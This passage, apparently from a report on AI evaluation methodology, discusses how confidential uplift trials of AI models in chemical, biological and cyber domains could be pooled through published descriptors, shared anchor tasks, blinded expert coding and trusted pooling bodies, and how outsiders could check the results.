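A trial team could publish its control rate so that reviewers don't have to guess a range for it. If a fact is too dangerous to publish, the team could show it to a few trusted people, who would release only a judgement or a pooled result. How much either approach can achieve depends on how much has to stay secret, and people disagree about that.

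### How much has to stay secret

Ho and Berg accept that withholding rubrics is probably partly justified. But they find that developers also leave out details that would hardly help an attacker, such as who probed a model for dangerous behaviour and how hard they tried to bring out its full abilities. They suggest incentives may play a role, because a company that finds little biological risk can avoid extra safety work.

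McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. They note that different teams often run and review these tests under commercial deadlines, which makes mistakes more likely. Some omissions may therefore be oversights, which a checklist could fix more easily than deliberate concealment.

Difficulty figures become dangerous when they cover individual steps. The table gives invented results for a three-step task, with each step's rate calculated among people who finished the previous step.

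| | Success without AI access | Success with AI access |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Step 2 | 5% | 40% |
| Step 3 | 70% | 72% |
| Whole task | 2.8% | 24.5% |

The row for step 2 would show an attacker that most people fail there and that AI access gets many of them past it. A rubric can reveal the same thing without any results, because a step worth 40 of the 100 marks presumably matters. To pool the trial, a reviewer needs only the bottom row and the number of participants in each group.

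Publishing the bottom row also carries some risk, since it shows that AI access turned a rare success into a fairly common one. But a developer who announces that a model has crossed a danger threshold has already revealed roughly that. So there is good reason to keep tasks, rubrics and step-by-step results secret, but the case for withholding whole-task results is usually weak.

This distinction no longer holds if a trial tests only one step. The label then matters more than the number. A 5% success rate in the control group reveals little if the task is described only as "a laboratory task", but it identifies a bottleneck if the technique is named.

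### Publishing descriptors but not the task

The simplest arrangement is for every team to publish a few facts about its trial, including the control rate (or both average scores), the spread of scores, the standard error, the size of each group, the type of rubric and a broad task category. It would also say whether another trial had used the same tasks, graders or control group. A reviewer could then put many of the results on a common scale, weight them properly and allow for correlated errors.

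Two sets of guidelines, the Frontier Model Forum's tiers and STREAM, already cover part of this list. The table compares the list with both.

| Descriptor | Frontier Model Forum | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Control rate or score | Public | Required if people took the test |
| Spread of scores | Not listed | Not required |
| Standard error | Not listed, though concerns about statistical power are public | Some measure of uncertainty required for full credit |
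| Type of rubric | Public in outline; for uplift studies, details go to trusted networks or stay private | Required, along with who wrote the rubric and how well human graders agreed |
| Task category | General domain public; the sub-domain may depend on the result | Required, with an example question that may be redacted |
| Reuse of tasks or controls | Not listed | Not required |

The Forum says that reports on human participants should state how the participants performed, because readers need this to interpret the results and disclosing it "likely would not exacerbate risks". Anthropic is a member, but later that year it published a headline ratio of 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5 without the control group's score. Developers could disclose more about participants' performance just by following their own industry body's advice.

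If a team doesn't report the spread of scores, readers can still calculate it from each group's size and the standard error of its average score. The standard deviation equals that standard error multiplied by the square root of the group's size. For example, if 16 people have an average score with a standard error of 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.05 × 4, or 0.20.

Neither set of guidelines asks whether trials share tasks or controls, although one harmless sentence would answer the question.

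STREAM has 28 criteria, and a report can earn full, half or no credit on each. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for benchmarks, in which a model answers questions alone and human results serve at most as a comparison. They warn that it is not sufficient for uplift studies. Their provisional advice for those studies focuses on how the task was designed, who took part, what training participants had in using AI, and which safeguards were active.

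The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* comes closer to what a meta-analyst needs. It asks researchers to report averages, standard deviations, group sizes, exact p-values and important moderators. But it also asks them to put rubrics and anonymised data on every participant in public repositories, and a team studying biological weapons could hardly publish its rubrics.

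STREAM also includes an example of a difficulty figure that is hard to compare across tests. In a model answer, McCaslin and colleagues print a heavily redacted question about modifying a pathogen and say it is in the 54th percentile of the test for difficulty. The percentile ranks the question only against others on the same test, and a middling question on a hard test may be harder than the hardest question on an easy one. The share of unaided people who got the question right, which STREAM also allows, is easier to compare across tests.

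Even with descriptors, outsiders have to rely on each developer's labels. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in its report. The institute could confirm that the task fits the developer's description. But if it saw only one developer's task, it could not tell whether another developer's "virology task" was similar.

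Some experts consulted by the Forum want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. This makes sense for pooling, because a combined result near zero is reassuring only if the tasks included the hardest steps. But the rubric would still be unsafe to publish, because someone could use it as an answer key whether or not the model helped participants.

### Linking trials through harmless tasks

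An anchor task is a harmless task that several trials include alongside their secret ones, much as examiners use common questions to compare different versions of an exam. The teams can publish their results on the anchor, or share them only with the reviewer, without revealing the secret tasks.

Suppose the control arms of two trials, F and G, have the same success rate on their hidden tasks but different rates on the anchor.

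| | Trial F | Trial G |
|---|---|---|
| Control rate on the anchor | 60% (odds 1.5) | 40% (odds 0.67) |
| Control rate on the hidden task | 30% (odds 0.43) | 30% (odds 0.43) |
| Anchor odds divided by hidden-task odds | 3.5 | 1.56 |

Trial F's hidden task was probably harder than trial G's, even though the control rate was 30% in both trials. Trial F's participants did better on the anchor, so they were probably more skilled, yet they did no better on their hidden task. If trial G's participants had attempted trial F's task, their odds of success would have been 0.67 / 3.5, or 0.19, which is a success rate of 16%.

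A shared anchor task lets a reviewer separate task difficulty from participant skill and use both as moderators. This works only if success on the anchor and on the hidden tasks depends on the same ability. If the anchor tests pipetting and the hidden tasks test planning, trial F may have recruited people who are better only at pipetting.

The link is also imprecise in small trials. On the odds scale, trial F's hidden task is 2.25 times as hard as trial G's (3.5 / 1.56). With 50 people in each control arm, the 95% interval for that figure is about 0.7 to 7.3 if each person's two results are unrelated. More anchors would narrow the interval, but participants in some trials already work for many hours.

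Reviewers can be badly wrong if they use an anchor to predict uplift on a hidden task. Suppose that in trial F, AI access multiplies the odds of success by 6 on the anchor but by only 1.5 on the hidden task. With AI access, the odds are then 9 on the anchor (a success rate of 90%) and 0.64 on the hidden task (39%). The anchor odds are 14 times the hidden-task odds, compared with 3.5 times in the control arm. A reviewer who assumed the same uplift on both tasks would overestimate the odds ratio for AI access on the hidden task by a factor of four.

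Such a gap is likely, partly because a model may answer harmless questions freely and refuse hazardous ones. In the cyber trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants with AI access met refusals even though they were working on practice systems. A harmless anchor may also resemble common textbook exercises, on which models have had far more training.

AI access can change what a score measures. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of a programming test that measures syntax, logic and debugging as separate skills. With AI help, the test may measure only a single skill, getting the task done. Scores on an anchor and a hidden task could then be closely related in the control arm but barely related in the AI arm. It is safer to link trials only through their control arms and to treat uplift on the anchor as a separate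 finding.

Suitable anchors partly exist already, such as the cell culture task in Hong's laboratory trial. For cyber trials, Aguirre and colleagues recommend that researchers standardise uplift benchmarks and develop tools to collect and analyse the data. Cyber may be the easiest place to start because teams can copy a practice computer system far more easily than a laboratory. But the AI agent that solved all of RAND's challenges in under an hour shows how soon a standard task can become too easy to measure uplift.

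The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed shared libraries of tasks that a consortium of organisations would contribute to. They expected "huge economies of scale", since research teams now keep reinventing their methods. One interviewee suggested asking domain experts and decision-makers beforehand how well each task represents the real-world activity, and recording what they would conclude from different results. Others wanted standard control conditions for common settings, so that one trial would not compare AI access with a search engine while another compared it with a human expert.

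A shared library would still need variety, because results from a few tasks are weak evidence about performance on others. Once the tasks had circulated widely, developers might also train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. The consortium would therefore have to retire old tasks gradually, keeping enough of them in each new trial to link its results to those of earlier trials.

Paskov and colleagues also report calls for versioned infrastructure, in which developers keep fixed, clearly labeled versions of a model available. One interviewee said that a model had begun refusing far more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. Developers could let researchers use old versions in a secure environment without releasing them to the public.

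Versioned models would help with pooling as well as with single trials. A team testing a new model on a new task could randomly assign some participants to use the previous model. Comparing them with participants who used the new model would show how much more the new model helps on the same task. Reviewers could then begin to separate progress in AI from changes in task difficulty, though each trial would need another group of participants.

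### Expert codes made without seeing the results

Someone has to read two hidden tasks to tell whether they are alike, because descriptors and anchors don't show this. A panel of security-cleared experts could read the full tasks and rubrics from several developers, without seeing any results, and code each task on a common form. They would record how hard the task is for an unaided novice and whether it mainly involves finding information, designing something or working by hand. They would also judge how similar each pair of tasks is.

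The experts need to finish before they see the results. Otherwise they could settle on a grouping that happens to fit a handful of effects, as in the earlier example with five trials.

The experts will have read the tasks, so they could also judge exchangeability better than an outsider. They could rank the tasks by expected uplift and later compare the ranking with the results. If they expect clear differences, a reviewer could group the trials by the experts' codes or use the codes as moderators in a meta-regression.

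The panel should publish how well its members agreed. Suppose two experts judge whether the tasks in each of the 28 possible pairs among eight tasks are similar enough to pool. Both say yes to seven pairs and no to 15. They disagree about the other six, with each expert saying yes to three of them. They therefore agree on 22 of the 28 pairs, or 79%.

But each expert said yes to 10 pairs, so two people making that many yes judgements at random would agree (10/28)² + (18/28)², or 54%, of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

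κ = (0.79 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.53

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the experts agreed only moderately. A reviewer should check whether using one expert's groups instead of the other's changes the pooled result.

Experts could agree closely about which tasks are hard and still be wrong, since they often forget what beginners find hard. Once the experts have finalized their difficulty codes, a reviewer can compare the codes with the success rates in the control groups. If, among similar participants, control groups succeed most often on the tasks rated hardest, something is wrong with the codes or the trials.

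Amazon's technical and operational graders judged the same plans very differently, so a panel should include both kinds of expert and report their codes separately.

It may be hard to find panel members who are qualified, cleared and independent. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts on uplift trials, and their later interviewees often recommended people who were already on the list. Some candidates will have designed one of the tasks. Others will remember a published result once they recognise the trial, so removing the names of companies and models would help only partly.

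Publishing the difficulty codes could also be hazardous. If the panel labelled a task "very hard without help" and the developer reported a large uplift on it, the two together would point to a bottleneck that AI access removes. The panel could avoid this by publishing its similarity judgements and giving the difficulty codes only to the analyst, who would report how uplift changes with difficulty across all the trials.

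Bringing several developers' most sensitive tasks together creates a more serious risk. The experts could reduce it by reading each set on the developer's own premises. The Forum would probably need to clarify its tiers first. Detailed methods may go to trusted members of the research community, but private datasets may go only to developers, evaluators and national security officials who need them for a decision. It is unclear whether an expert who codes tasks for a meta-analysis counts as an evaluator.

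No team appears to have published blinded codes for hidden uplift tasks. The nearest precedent is an advisory board such as the one that assessed the risks of publishing Hong's laboratory trial. An interviewee quoted by Paskov and colleagues recommended such boards for studies with security or proprietary concerns, with members from both the subject area and the wider scientific community. Their members already see sensitive material, so having them code the tasks would add to their work but expose little more of that material.

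### Pooling by a trusted body

In the most ambitious arrangement, developers would give their tasks, rubrics and participants' scores to a trusted body, which would publish only the pooled effect, the heterogeneity and the influence of moderators. The body could have one team of graders mark every written plan with the same rubric. This would put similar planning tasks on a common scale, which recalculating from published ratios cannot do.

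The body could also study moderators within each trial. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that someone who has never used generative AI may gain little from it at first and much more after six months of learning. With data on each participant, an analyst could estimate how uplift varies with experience in each trial, then pool those estimates. Everyone in a trial does the same task, so differences between hidden tasks would not distort the comparison between more and less experienced participants.

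More detail about participants would not make up for a lack of trials. If only five developers contributed, the estimate of τ² would still be very rough. The body might learn a lot about who benefits from AI access and still be unable to forecast the uplift on a sixth task.

Developers could keep their data and take part in a distributed analysis instead. The body would send every developer the same program, and each would run it and return an effect, a standard error and the agreed codes. The US Food and Drug Administration monitors drug safety in a similar way. Insurers and health systems keep their patients' records, run the agency's programs and send back summaries.

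A distributed analysis would avoid creating a single store of dangerous material for someone to steal. It would also stop one developer from reporting an odds ratio while another reports a ratio of average scores. But the body pooling the results couldn't regrade the plans, and it would have to trust that each developer ran the program on the complete data.

A pooled result can reveal information about a single trial. Suppose the average uplift in four equally weighted trials is 10 points, and it rises to 14 when a fifth trial joins. Anyone can then work out that the fifth trial found an uplift of 5 × 14 − 4 × 10 = 30 points. If only one trial recruited experts, the pooled effect for experts is that trial's result. The body should therefore update the average only after several new trials have joined, and should not report results for any category with only one or two trials.

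The Frontier Model Forum is one candidate for this role. It has suggested that evaluators could share proprietary datasets through networks such as the Forum. Developers might cooperate readily with their own industry body, but outsiders would have reason to doubt a reassuring result from an organisation whose members made the models.

Government institutes are more independent of the developers and can give staff security clearance. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND's cyber trial, so it has experience with uplift research. Ho and Berg suggest that readers might trust developers' evaluations less than those by that institute, its American counterpart, RAND or the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They caution that these third parties may not get access to the latest models before release, and that some third-party evaluations did not name the models they tested. A pooled estimate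 for unnamed models would be of little use in decisions about a particular one.

No institute or developer appears to have published a pooled analysis of several organisations' confidential uplift trials. Amazon applied the same criteria across four domains, but within a single company. Paskov and colleagues argue that public and philanthropic funders are well placed to support work that no single organisation has an incentive to do. Running a pooling body is work of that kind.

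Any such body would need to obtain publishing rights before it saw the data. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that contracts can secure these rights, though the terms depend on how much the researchers and the developer need each other. A body that relied on voluntary contributions could lose them after an unwelcome result. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that policymakers require developers to report the uplift their models may provide, and such a rule could also require contributions to a pooled analysis.

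### How outsiders could check the result

Outsiders can't rerun an analysis of secret data, but they can check its plan and its code. The body pooling the results could register its plan in advance, along with a list of every trial that developers had started, so that readers would notice if one were left out. It could also publish its code so that anyone could run it on simulated trials with a known average effect and see whether it recovered that average.

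This would catch faulty calculations but not altered data. To guard against that, each developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its data file when the trial ends, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits the file but reveals nothing useful about its contents. An auditor with access to the file could later confirm that the body had used the original, although a fingerprint can't show that the developer recorded the data honestly.

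A second cleared team should also analyse the data. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* distinguishes rerunning the same analysis from trying other reasonable methods, which is the more demanding check. It cites a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original, but only 34% came close to the original estimate. The second team should therefore choose its own methods, and the body should publish both teams' results.

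Reviewers often repeat a meta-analysis with each trial left out in turn, to see whether a single result drives the average. Publishing all those averages would let readers calculate every trial's effect by subtraction, so the check would have to stay private. The second team could run it and report only whether the conclusion held.
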